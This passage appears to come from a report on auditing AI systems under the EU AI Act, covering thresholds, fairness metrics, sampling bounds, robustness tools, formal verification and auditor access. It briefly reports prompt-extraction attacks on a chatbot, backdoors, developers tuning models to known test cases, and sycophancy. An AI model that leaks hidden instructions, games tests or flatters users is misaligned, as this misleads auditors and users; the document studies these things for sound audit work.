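The formula was written for attacks on chatbots, but it also works for the loan model. Let the pass rate be the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model approves, so that the 9% limit on wrongful refusals becomes a floor of 91%. If the supplier claims 95% and tolerates a fall of 2 percentage points, the required rate is max(91%, 93%) = 93%. A measured rate of 92% is above the floor but fails because it is more than 2 points below what the supplier promised its customers.

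Now suppose the supplier claims only 92%. Subtracting the tolerance gives 90%, which is below the 91% floor, so the required rate is 91%. The same model, still measured at 92%, passes.

The rule thus rewards a provider for claiming lower accuracy. A low claim has a commercial cost, because the Act requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, where buyers can compare them. A generous tolerance also lowers the required rate, but less conspicuously. With a claim of 95% and a tolerance of 4 points, the required rate is again 91%. Only the floor limits how low the required rate can go, and no harmonised standard yet sets a floor for lending. For now, the supplier would have to propose the claim, the tolerance and the floor itself.

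The software checks that the measured rate is at least the required rate and that the required rate is at least the floor. The formula already guarantees the second condition, so checking it is useful only if someone enters the required rate by hand. All three figures and their sources go into the evidence record, where an assessor can dispute them.

### The bias test

A chatbot that gives financial advice does not approve or refuse anyone, so approval rates cannot reveal bias in its answers. Paul and Nandy instead send it the same request many times and vary only one implied characteristic of the person asking, such as age band, income bracket, nationality or gender. They then compare eight features of the answers:

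- how positive the advice is
- whether it stresses caution or opportunity
- how much it hedges
- how many direct instructions it gives
- how difficult the language is
- how many claims it makes per 100 words or word fragments
- how often it adds disclaimers or refuses
- how often it gives concrete figures

For each feature, a statistical test checks whether the differences between demographic groups are larger than chance would explain. If the eight tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Paul and Nandy use the Holm correction to keep this overall risk to 5%. The difference with the smallest p-value counts as significant only if that value is at most 5%/8, the next only if its value is at most 5%/7, and so on. The system passes only if no feature shows a significant difference.

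Under this pass rule, a provider can make the test easier by asking fewer questions, because even a large difference may not reach significance in a small sample. A trivial difference can also fail the system if the test has very many questions. A better rule would also set the largest acceptable difference and require enough questions to detect it. The eight features are only a selection, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the test will miss any bias these features do not capture.

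The loan model returns a single number, so a comparable test would change only an applicant's age or sex and check whether the score changes. A model that never receives the applicant's sex automatically passes the test for sex. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) lists withholding such attributes, known as fairness through unawareness, among the common definitions of fairness. This definition is weak for lending because other facts on the form, such as part-time work or a career break, can reveal much the same information.

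### Two case studies

Paul and Nandy applied the method to two company systems and compared the results with manual audits by legal and engineering experts. One system was a chatbot for a regulated advisory service, which they place in the same high-risk category as the loan model. It answered 12,000 queries a day using 84,000 documents. The software found all eight problems that the manual audit had confirmed.

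Some of these problems were serious. The company rebuilt the document collection every week without reassessing the chatbot. On a fixed set of 500 questions, the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1% over six weeks. Staff reviewed only 50 of the 12,000 daily answers. A third of the 42,000 examples used to adapt the model came from a contractor with no documented quality process. In the bias test, three of the eight features varied with the user's implied demographics. The emphasis on caution or opportunity and the number of direct instructions varied most.

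In the attack tests, 23% of 200 attacks made the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions and 8% obtained advice it was supposed to withhold. Paul and Nandy report that both results failed the threshold. Although they argue for declaring the floor, baseline and tolerance, they do not give the ones they used, so readers cannot repeat the calculation.

The other system wrote 3,500 marketing texts a day and was not high-risk. For this system, the software matched all four findings of the manual audit. For example, the company had not marked the texts as AI-generated in machine-readable form, and had kept no record of which products dominated the old advertising copy the system was trained on. The safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful texts, but let through 34% of 150 texts that were technically true but misleading. The filter would have done extremely well on a criterion that tested only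 openly harmful texts.

The software-based audit of the chatbot took 18 hours of labour, compared with 72 for the manual audit. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing failures the software flagged, so the saving came mainly from automating the collection of evidence. These figures exclude the work a company would have to do when first using the method, which includes writing its test questions and agreeing on its thresholds.

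The results are encouraging, but two systems are a small sample, and what counts as a failure depends on Paul and Nandy's reading of the law. Matching the manual audit also does not show that either method found every problem, because the two would still agree if both had missed a ninth one in the chatbot. The paper does not mention planting known faults to see how many each method caught, or whether Paul and Nandy set their criteria before they saw the auditors' findings.

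### Choosing among fairness metrics

Bias is the hardest criterion to set for the loan model, because reasonable definitions of fairness contradict each other. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* sorts the usual credit-scoring metrics into three families: independence, separation and sufficiency. The invented figures below show how one model performs on each, with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

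| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 900 | 700 |
| Would default | 100 | 300 |
| Approved, would repay | 855 (95%) | 665 (95%) |
| Approved, would default | 40 (40%) | 120 (40%) |
| All approved | 895 (89.5%) | 785 (78.5%) |
| Defaults among the approved | 4.5% | 15.3% |

Separation requires equal error rates, and the model satisfies it exactly. In both groups it wrongly refuses 5% of creditworthy applicants and correctly refuses 60% of those who would default, so it also meets both of the supplier's accuracy criteria. Independence requires equal approval rates, but the model's differ by 11 percentage points. Under sufficiency, approved applicants should be equally likely to repay in both groups, but those from group B default more than three times as often.

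If the supplier equalised the approval rates by approving 110 more people from group B, at least 75 of them would default, because only 35 creditworthy applicants in that group are still without a loan. If it instead refused 110 more people from group A, at least 70 of them would have repaid, and the group's wrongful refusal rate would rise to at least 12.8%, well above the 9% limit. Better engineering would not remove the conflict, because even a perfect model would approve 900 applicants from group A and 700 from group B.

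People also disagree about how large a gap is acceptable. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants who assessed a credit model chose different fairness metrics and set thresholds ranging from about 1% to 15%. The 11-point gap in approval rates would pass with a 15% threshold but fail with a 10% threshold.

EU law does not specify a metric for discrimination. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act relies on existing EU law to define discrimination, which can be direct or indirect. Roughly, a lender discriminates directly if it treats a woman worse because she is a woman, and indirectly if an apparently neutral rule puts women at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. A gap in approval rates can be evidence of indirect discrimination, but whether the lender has a sufficient justification is a legal question.

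Measurement and legal judgment can work together, as in the case of Facebook's job advertisements. Napolitano recounts that the campaign group Global Witness found a striking gender gap in who saw them. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights then concluded in February 2025, and France's equalities regulator in October 2025, that Facebook's algorithm delivered the advertisements in a discriminatory way.

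To measure such gaps, the supplier has to know which group applicants belong to. Data on ethnicity, religion and health have special legal protection. The amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets providers of high-risk systems use these data to detect and correct bias, but only if they cannot do so with other data, including synthetic data. The provider must also not share the data with other parties, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Data on age and sex do not have this special protection, so the supplier can test for gaps between men and women without relying on the exception.

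### Whether numbers expose the judgment or hide it

Paul and Nandy believe that declared numbers make legal judgments easier to challenge. Without them, an auditor's decision about what is "appropriate" goes unrecorded. If the loan supplier records that it requires equal error rates, gives its reasons and states a tolerance of 2 points, an authority can reject the metric, the reasons or the tolerance.

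Corrêa and Mönig (2024) are more cautious in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, arguing that ethics rarely allows easy yes-or-no answers and that minimum requirements have to depend on the context. A pass mark can conceal this dependence. If the supplier tests only for equal error rates, its report shows a pass on fairness, and a busy reader will not learn about the 11-point gap in approvals. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues likewise fear that providers will comply superficially and pay too little attention to the values behind their metrics. They still want metrics and thresholds, but they want the reasoning behind each one recorded.

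People also disagree about who may make these choices. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, doubt that technical standards bodies are entitled to settle contested questions of fairness that lawmakers left open. The bodies could decide alone, arguably without legitimacy, or seek a consensus that may not exist among opposing interests. Other groups do take part. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the European Trade Union Confederation contributed to the drafts on risk management and bias. But contributing comments does not give a group a vote, and if the final standards avoid the hard questions, providers will again have to make the choices themselves.

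Paul and Nandy have the better argument when it comes to authorities, since a written threshold with reasons is easier to challenge than the word "appropriate". Their argument is much weaker for applicants, who cannot see the technical documentation that justifies the threshold. A refused applicant could read in the loan model's public instructions for use that it wrongly refuses fewer than 9% of creditworthy people, but not why the supplier settled on 9%, or that it considered and rejected equal approval rates. The supplier could remedy much of this by publishing the results for the metrics it rejected as well as those it chose.

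## What testing from the outside can prove

Anyone who can submit applications to the invented loan model and see the scores can test it, even without access to its parameters. The tester learns how often the model fails in a sample, but the true failure rate could be higher. The supplier's pass rule therefore compares the 9% limit with an upper confidence bound rather than the measured rate. The gap between the bound and the measured rate depends mainly on the number of tests.

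### Tests without a single failure

Suppose the loan-scoring software occasionally reads a blank field as three missed payments, and the supplier wants this to affect fewer than 0.1% of applications, or 100 a year. (All figures for the loan model are invented.) If the true failure rate is p, a randomly chosen application passes with probability 1 − p, and n applications chosen independently all pass with probability (1 − p)^n.

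At a failure rate of 0.1%, a run of 1,000 tests would still be free of failures about 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence. The supplier needs a run so long that a model at the limit would complete it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.001)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

It takes 2,995 failure-free tests to show, at 95% confidence, that a model's failure rate is below 0.1%. This means that a model that fails 0.1% of the time or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. It doesn't mean that a model that passes has a 95% probability of being below that rate, because that probability also depends on how reliable such models usually are.

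| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion |

For small rates, the number of tests needed for 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the limit, so a limit ten times as strict needs ten times as many tests. The great strength of outside testing is that this number doesn't depend on the model's size or design, so 2,995 tests prove as much about an enormous neural network as about a three-line rule.

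The tests have to be independent, however. If the supplier takes 200 applications and makes 15 copies of each with a different surname, it has run 3,000 tests but learned little more than it would have from 200.

### When some tests fail

Now suppose that five of 3,000 tests fail. The observed rate is 5/3,000, or about 0.17%. For the upper bound, the supplier looks for the failure rate at which five failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time:

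Σ C(3000, k) pᵏ (1 − p)^(3000−k) = 0.05, summed over k = 0 to 5.

The solution is p ≈ 0.35%, about twice the observed rate. The model has not met the 0.1% limit, and the supplier could not claim 0.3% either.

To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the supplier would need 2,995 tests with no failures, or about 4,740 with one. It must choose the number of tests beforehand. If it plans 2,995, sees a failure and then extends the run, it gives a bad model a second chance to pass, and the stated confidence no longer holds.

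The same calculation works for the limit on wrongful refusals, where failures are common. If the test includes 3,000 creditworthy applicants, the model can wrongly refuse at most about 243 of them (8.1%) for the upper bound to stay below 9%, so a measured rate of 8.5% would fail.

Small groups are much harder to test. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of its members. The model passes for this group only if it wrongly refuses at most one of them, because two refusals put the upper bound at 10.1%. Even if the true rate for the group were 5%, well within the limit, the model would fail about four times in five. To give such a model an 80% chance of passing, the supplier needs about 270 creditworthy members of the group. A random sample would have to include 13,500 creditworthy people to contain that many, so it makes more sense to sample the group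 more heavily and correct for this in the overall figure.

Even that is not enough for the misread blank fields, because the group submits only 2,000 applications a year, and if all of them passed, the upper bound would still be 0.15%. A good overall result does not help either, because if the software misread 4% of the group's forms and nobody else's, the rate for all applicants would be 0.08%, which is within the limit.

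### The two-stage certificate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes basing an official certificate on outside tests of this kind. Because the law does not set thresholds, the procedure separates choosing a threshold from measuring the system.

In the first stage, a public authority sets the tolerated failure rate, δ, and the input domain, ε, which specifies the small changes the system must withstand, such as glare on a camera lens or different formatting of a question. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which allows for some accidents in return for mobility. In the second stage, the developer tests the system and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate within ε. The system receives a certificate only if this bound is no higher than δ.

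For the loan model, an authority might require that changing the amounts on a form by up to 1% reverse the decision in at most 0.1% of cases. A testing company could check this without seeing the model's parameters, and another could repeat the test and overturn the certificate. This is an advantage over documents that only describe a careful process. Levy and Perl admit, however, that no major jurisdiction has set such a limit yet.

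The certificate covers only stability under small changes. A model that refused every applicant would pass, because it would never reverse a decision. Levy and Perl leave fairness, explanations and inputs outside ε to other rules. The loan supplier would therefore need both this certificate and its limit on wrongful refusals.

### How RoMA and gRoMA estimate failures

The second stage uses two existing tools for neural networks that sort inputs into categories. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, introduced the first, whose name stands for Robustness Measurement and Assessment. It examines the surroundings of a single input, for example one photograph:

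1. It makes many copies of the photograph, each with small random changes no larger than ε.
2. It runs every copy through the network and records the highest confidence score that the network gives to any wrong category.
3. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, it applies the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ for a suitable λ, and tests again. If the scores are still not normal, it stops without a result.
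4. It calculates how many standard deviations separate the average score from a chosen threshold, and reads the probability of crossing the threshold off the normal curve.

In one of Levy and Katz's examples, the scores for 10,000 randomly changed copies of an image average 0.499, with a standard deviation of about 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so roughly 96% of random changes score below it and the other 4% count as failures.

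Choosing the threshold is a judgment about safety. With a threshold of 0.6, a wrong answer given with 55% confidence does not count as a failure. Levy and Katz justify this by saying that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low. The invented lender's system refuses the applicant without any such warning. Levy and Perl use δ both for this threshold and for the tolerated failure rate, and their first stage does not ask the authority to set the threshold separately. The authority should be asked to do so, because a higher threshold makes any network look safer.

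Levy and Katz use a normal curve to reduce the number of tests needed. They consider it infeasible to count failures directly, since failures can be so rare that a sample of reasonable size contains none. But the curve's estimate is also hardest to check when failures are that rare. When 4% of copies fail, 10,000 copies contain about 400 failures, enough to check the estimate by counting. A rate of one in a billion corresponds to a point six standard deviations above the average, while a sample of 1,000 rarely extends beyond four, so the estimate relies on the curve's shape in a region with no data. Levy and Katz regard the normality test as a guarantee of soundness, but it can show only that the sample is compatible with a normal curve.

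The scores also often have to be transformed to fit a normal distribution. Levy and Katz used 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, and fewer than 13% of them gave normally distributed scores at first. With the transformation, RoMA returned a result in 82% of runs in one experiment and 90% in another. If the network handles the images without a result unusually badly, an average over the others is too favourable.

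RoMA describes one input at a time, and *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends it to whole categories. The tool draws a sample of inputs from a category, runs RoMA on each one and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. Under this inequality, the probability that the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).

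One study tested a network with about 800,000 parameters on 100 images from each CIFAR-10 category. Robustness ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, with an error margin of five percentage points. For every category, the study put the chance of a larger error below 0.16%. That figure depends on assuming that the individual results lie within five standard deviations. If one assumes only that they lie between 0 and 1, the chance of overstating the robustness by more than five points could be as high as e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

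A more serious problem is that gRoMA skips every input that the network misclassifies before the input is altered. The network in this experiment got 6.3% of ordinary test images wrong, yet every robustness score was above 99.5%. Someone who took these scores as a measure of reliability would underestimate the error rate more than tenfold.

### The comparison with exact counting

Levy and Perl cite evidence that RoMA's estimates differ from the true rates by less than 1%, and mention aviation networks with 300 neurons. The evidence comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compares RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input space into ever smaller regions until it can classify each as safe or unsafe. The comparison covered seven small artificial networks and five networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions.

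| Network | Failure rate, Exact Count | Failure rate, RoMA | Time, Exact Count | Time, RoMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 20.88% | 20.76% | 13 min | 8 min |
| Model_2_56 | 55.44% | 54.44% | 6 min | 8 min |
| Model_2_68 | 68.20% | 67.94% | 4 min | 8 min |
| Model_5_09 | 10.60% | 9.64% | 44 min | 8 min |
| Model_5_50 | 50.33% | 50.48% | 62 min | 8 min |
| Model_5_95 | 95.35% | 95.41% | 59 min | 7 min |
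| Model_10_76 | no result | 77.22% | stopped after 24 h | 8 min |
| Five ACAS Xu networks | no result | 0.82% to 2.79% | stopped after 24 h | 10 to 15 min |

The close agreement is limited to six artificial networks. Exact Count did not finish on any of the aviation networks, so nobody knows how accurate RoMA was on those.

The failure rates in the comparison are also high, from about 10% to 95%. An error of one percentage point hardly matters when the rate is 50%, but it is ten times a limit of 0.1%. It can matter even at the rates in the table. If the limit were 10%, the fourth network would have passed on RoMA's estimate of 9.64%, although its true rate was 10.60%. RoMA's estimate was too low for four of the six networks.

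### Text and the normality assumption

Levy and colleagues also tried RoMA on two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, trained to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. When they replaced words with others of similar meaning, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of the sentences with one version and 75% with the other.

RoMA worked less well on typing mistakes. The researchers took 500 sentences and made 500 misspelled variants of each. The scores failed the normality test even after transformation, so RoMA could not give its guarantee. Its estimates of 94.44% and 93.94% were still close to the true figures of 94.61% and 93.84%, which the researchers found by trying every possible single-letter replacement, since the number of these is limited.

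Levy and Perl agree that such a result cannot support a certificate, even if it is accurate. They suggest either trying every possible input, which is rarely feasible, or changing ε until the scores are normally distributed, for instance by testing synonyms instead of typing mistakes. The second suggestion is backwards, because an authority chooses ε to reflect the typing mistakes real users make, and users will keep making them after the certificate covers only synonyms. Levy and Perl want the certificate to flag what it leaves out, but a buyer may need a certificate that covers it.

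The invented loan model would probably fail the normality test too. A decision tree returns the same number until an input crosses one of its branching points, so small changes to a form produce a few distinct scores rather than a smooth curve. But with a limit of 0.1%, the supplier can instead draw 2,995 applications, make one random change to each and count how many decisions are reversed. If none are, the result holds however the scores are distributed.

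### One failure in a billion

Direct counting becomes impractical at the rates that aviation demands. Levy and Perl adopt the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) and say that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the required sample in advance. They do not give the number. At 99% confidence and with a margin of 10⁻⁹, it is

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

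At a million tests per second, this would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure formula needs 4.6 billion tests, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more tests because it allows for results that vary widely, while results vary very little when failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough, but here it rules out every system because none could complete that many tests. Even 4.6 billion tests would be feasible only with that many independent, realistic inputs, such as photographs of pedestrians, which are harder to obtain than computing time.

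Their case study is a camera system that makes a car brake in an emergency. They divide the risk into three conditions: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Each condition receives its own limit and a weight for how often it occurs:

total risk ≈ Σ (weight of the condition × probability of failure in that condition) ≤ 10⁻⁹.

This is a sensible way to break a single limit into parts that engineers can work on. But the paper does not report a sample size, a measured failure rate or a certificate for any actual system. It describes what would happen if a system passed.

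The procedure also starts from photographs in which the network has already detected the pedestrian. If the network misses someone in a dark coat on a clear evening, the calculation omits that failure, though it is surely among those the public would most want to prevent.

Finally, the limit applies to an hour of driving, while RoMA estimates the probability that one random change to one image causes a mistake. If the camera takes 30 images a second, or 108,000 an hour, and each is a separate chance of disaster, the limit per image would be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵. This is too strict in one respect, since a car that misses a pedestrian in one image may detect the same person in the next. But consecutive images are similar, so one scratch can spoil hundreds in a row. To convert RoMA's estimate into an hourly figure, the developer needs a model of the whole braking system, which the paper does not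 include.

These objections weaken the first stage of the proposal much less than the second. An authority could publicly set a tolerated failure rate and an input domain, then require a simple count of failures on a fresh sample. This would work well for limits around 0.1% or 0.01%. For a limit of one in a billion, testing the network alone is not enough, and the developer would also need safeguards such as an independent second sensor.

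### Formal verification

Testing can find inputs that a network handles wrongly, but it can't rule out errors on inputs nobody tried. Formal verification proves that a network behaves correctly for every input in a specified region. For the loan model, a useful property to prove would be that an additional missed payment never lowers the estimated risk, whatever else is on the form.

A verifier searches the region for a counterexample, meaning an input that breaks the property. Finding one disproves the property, and showing that none exists proves it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains the usual method, which calculates limits on each layer's outputs from limits on its inputs.

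The computed limits always contain the true values but can be wider than necessary. In their example, two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. A crude method adds these ranges and concludes that y₁ + y₂ lies between −4 and 4, but x₂ cancels out, so the sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. If the property requires a sum below 3, the crude method cannot prove this, even though it is true. Better methods track how y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs. If the result is still inconclusive, the verifier splits the input region into smaller parts and checks each one. In the worst case, the number of parts grows exponentially with the size of the network.

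All of this requires the model's parameters, so a tester outside the supplier cannot do it. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that, in the worst case, a sound proof by black-box testing of any kind needs about as many queries as there are possible inputs. Any untested input could be the one that fails. A form with 300 yes-or-no questions can be filled in about 2 × 10⁹⁰ ways.

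*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen tools took part in this year's annual competition, on networks ranging from 100 parameters to 138 million. The smallest networks encode random logical formulas to test the verifiers themselves, and the largest classifies photographs. Levy and Perl's statement that formal methods are intractable beyond a few thousand neurons is therefore out of date. Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof for an image network with roughly 3.8 million parameters by dividing its weights between two graphics processors. On other networks, this method reduced peak memory use by 34% to 39%.

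But the size of a network can be a misleading measure of what the tools prove. For image classifiers, the property usually concerns one photograph and very small changes to its pixels, so a proof for 200 photographs covers only those photographs and slight variations of them. The easiest problems for the largest network involve changing a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are even harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers had to be shrunk to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters.

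Verification competitions also accept black-box tools such as SobolBox, which samples a network's inputs and searches around the most extreme outputs. Anyone can confirm a counterexample it finds by running the network. But when it reports that a property holds, an unsampled input could still break the property, so its developer calls the verdict "high-confidence but unsound". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists 1,122 such verdicts from SobolBox, more than from four of the other six tools. An auditor who ranked the tools by this count alone would rate SobolBox far too highly.

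Proofs also depend on the correctness of the software that produces them. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and some of its problems contain known counterexamples to catch faulty verifiers. Catching these faults matters more as AI begins to write verifiers. The tool that came second in 2026 was written mostly with an AI coding assistant over two months.

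Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. For an input very close to the limit, a proof about the network on paper may therefore not hold for the installed network. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another.

The most important limit on proofs in lending is that a model's parameters do not determine whether an applicant would repay. No proof can therefore establish that the model wrongly refuses fewer than 9% of creditworthy people, however much computing power is available, because that requires data on outcomes. Proofs are better suited to rules that the model must never break, like the one about missed payments. If the supplier had chosen an additive model, an inspector could check that rule by looking at a single curve.

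### What no sample covers

Every bound calculated from a sample holds only if the system later faces the same kind of inputs. Winter and colleagues state more exactly that training, test and future data should all come from the same unchanging process, with each case independent. Suppose the supplier's test shows a failure rate of 0.1% but included nobody who earns a living through delivery apps. If such people make up 10% of next year's applicants and the model fails for 5% of them, the overall rate will be about 0.6%. Testing more applicants of the old kind would tighten the bound without making it more correct. The supplier therefore has to compare the sample with the people who apply, and repeat the comparison later to detect drift.

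Winter and colleagues also require that developers never see the test data while they build the model. Suppose the supplier finds five failures in 3,000 applications, corrects the model for those five and runs the same test again. If there are no failures this time, the formula seems to give a failure rate below 0.1%. But the supplier has only shown that it can fix five known cases, and the rate for new applicants may be no better than before. It would be safer for the lender or a testing company to keep the test applications, replace them after each use and report only whether the model passed. Public benchmarks don't provide this protection because any developer can train on them.

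A weakness that random inputs rarely trigger is still dangerous if an attacker can trigger it on purpose. RoMA assumes that changes to the input are random, like scratches on a lens, and Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks from the certificate. They also warn that random samples can miss a "narrow but catastrophic" weakness. Suppose one loan application in ten million contains a combination of answers that makes the model approve someone who cannot repay. At 100,000 applications a year, the lender would see it by chance about once a century, but a dishonest broker who discovers the combination can use it on every application. The supplier therefore needs people to search for such weaknesses deliberately, and their success depends heavily on how much of the system they can see.

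## What access an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor is looking for the one-in-ten-million combination of answers that makes the invented loan model approve someone who cannot repay. An auditor who can only submit random applications needs about 30 million for a 95% chance of finding it. An auditor who has the parameters could use software to search the 500 trees for answers that together produce an unusually low score. An auditor who has the supplier's files might find that an engineer reported the same weakness in version 2.

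### Three kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the kinds of access an auditor can have. Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs and see the outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the whole model, including its parameters and intermediate results, and train it further. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how people developed and use the system, such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

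| Access | Questions about the loan model that it can answer | Questions that it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How often does the model wrongly refuse creditworthy people in a sample with known repayments? Does a typing mistake reverse a decision? Does the score change if only the applicant's age changes? | Does a rare combination of answers get anyone approved? Did the supplier train the model on the test loans? |
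| White-box | Which answers produce the most extreme scores? Can an extra missed payment ever lower the estimated risk? | Would the refused applicants have repaid? Why did the supplier choose this training data? |
| Outside-the-box | Which kinds of borrower are missing from the training data? What went wrong in earlier versions? How do the lender's staff treat borderline scores? | What score does version 4 give a particular applicant? Do the documents describe the model that is running? |

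There are also intermediate levels of access. Grey-box access reveals some of the internals, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for arrangements that let an auditor run any analysis on the parameters but not copy them.

### The case against relying on outputs

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond black-box queries and limited documentation. They argue that audits this limited miss too much. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) and inputs designed to make the model fail.

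The paper adds that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. That is true, but to check the limit on wrongful refusals, an auditor need only assume that the sample resembles next year's applicants. The objection is much stronger for the dishonest broker's combination, because an auditor can learn almost nothing about the worst case from an average.

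Outputs can also mislead an auditor. A model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still be biased in how it reaches decisions, and a developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases alone. A black-box auditor also sees only the combined result of all the system's parts. If the lender's software automatically refused everyone from certain postcodes after the model had scored them, the auditor might blame the model for the refusals.

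White-box access allows more powerful attacks. Many attacks need gradients, which show how the output would shift if each input changed slightly. Without this access, auditors can only estimate gradients from queries, which is slow. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model, whose parameters they had, and then trying them on the closed ones.

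Examining a model's internals can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. The paper's example is sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can test only whether the answers change when users say they are conservative or liberal, while a white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal state records the difference. If no classifier can recover the user's politics from that state, the model is unlikely to adapt its answers to them.

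These techniques suit neural networks better than the loan model. A decision tree's score changes in steps, so it has no useful gradients. Further training, which can reveal dangerous knowledge in a chatbot, would not do so in the loan model. Access to its parameters is useful mainly because software can search them for extreme scores and check rules such as the one about missed payments.

The argument for outside-the-box access applies to both kinds of model. Researchers who examined widely used image and text datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Internal test results help an auditor decide where to look next, and records of design choices help to trace a fault to its source. But even an auditor with a right to every file may find that an important record was never written. Verma and colleagues report that developers often consider documentation optional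 and too slow for a fast-moving industry.

### The case for outputs as the minimum

Companies will not show auditors everything, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) examines which form of access an audit cannot do without. It compares access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its parameters, and the trained model.

An auditor can't determine how the model behaves from any one of the first three kinds of access. The same loan data can produce many different models, depending on the settings and the learning method, and these models can differ in accuracy and fairness. To see how the system people will use behaves, an auditor needs access to the trained model. Black-box access is the weakest way to examine that model, and Cen and Alur compare such access to crash-testing a car without inspecting the parts.

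They consider this weakness partly an advantage. The developer reveals no parameters or personal data, and the auditor can test situations that have not yet arisen. The same test works after the design changes. If the invented supplier replaced its trees with a neural network that takes the same 300 facts, an auditor could rerun the old applications through it, whereas a white-box auditor would have to start over.

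Cen and Alur accept that auditors sometimes need more than a system's outputs. An auditor cannot tell from outputs what developers intended or whether they worked carefully, which can matter when a court assigns blame. Their example is Facebook's News Feed, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes when ranking posts. This amplified emotional content, and Facebook's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, through a whistleblower. An audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting much earlier.

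One way to decide how much further access an auditor needs is to treat the audit as a hypothesis test, with a starting assumption that resembles a legal presumption. Suppose a model may wrongly refuse at most 9% of creditworthy applicants, and the auditor tests it on 3,000 of them. If the supplier has to prove that the model complies, there can be at most about 243 wrongful refusals. If an authority has to prove a violation, there must be at least about 297. For any number in between, whoever carries the burden of proof loses. More evidence could settle such a case, which gives the auditor a specific reason to ask for it.

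### Where the two arguments differ

Both papers accept that black-box access is necessary in practice and often insufficient. Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny, and want every audit to report what access the auditor had. Cen and Alur expect an auditor to justify each increase in access beyond queries, partly because tailoring a procedure to each system's internals would not scale to thousands of systems.

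Cen and Alur mostly discuss compliance with a measurable rule, such as equal selection rates in hiring, and a sample of outputs is good evidence for that. Casper and colleagues worry about rare or deliberately triggered failures, which a sample will probably miss.

More recent evidence supports outside-the-box access in particular. The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic and found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion that the risk was very low, partly because of METR's own tests of the model. Querying the model would not have exposed the survey mistake, but METR also needed the tests, which reading the survey could not have replaced.

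For the loan model, it therefore makes sense for an auditor to examine the outputs first, then the supplier's files, and then the parameters. With outputs for loans whose repayment is known, the auditor can measure how often the model wrongly refuses applicants, which is what matters most to them. The files show whether the test was fair, such as whether engineers had already trained the model on the test loans. The parameters matter most for fraud and for rules that the model must never break.

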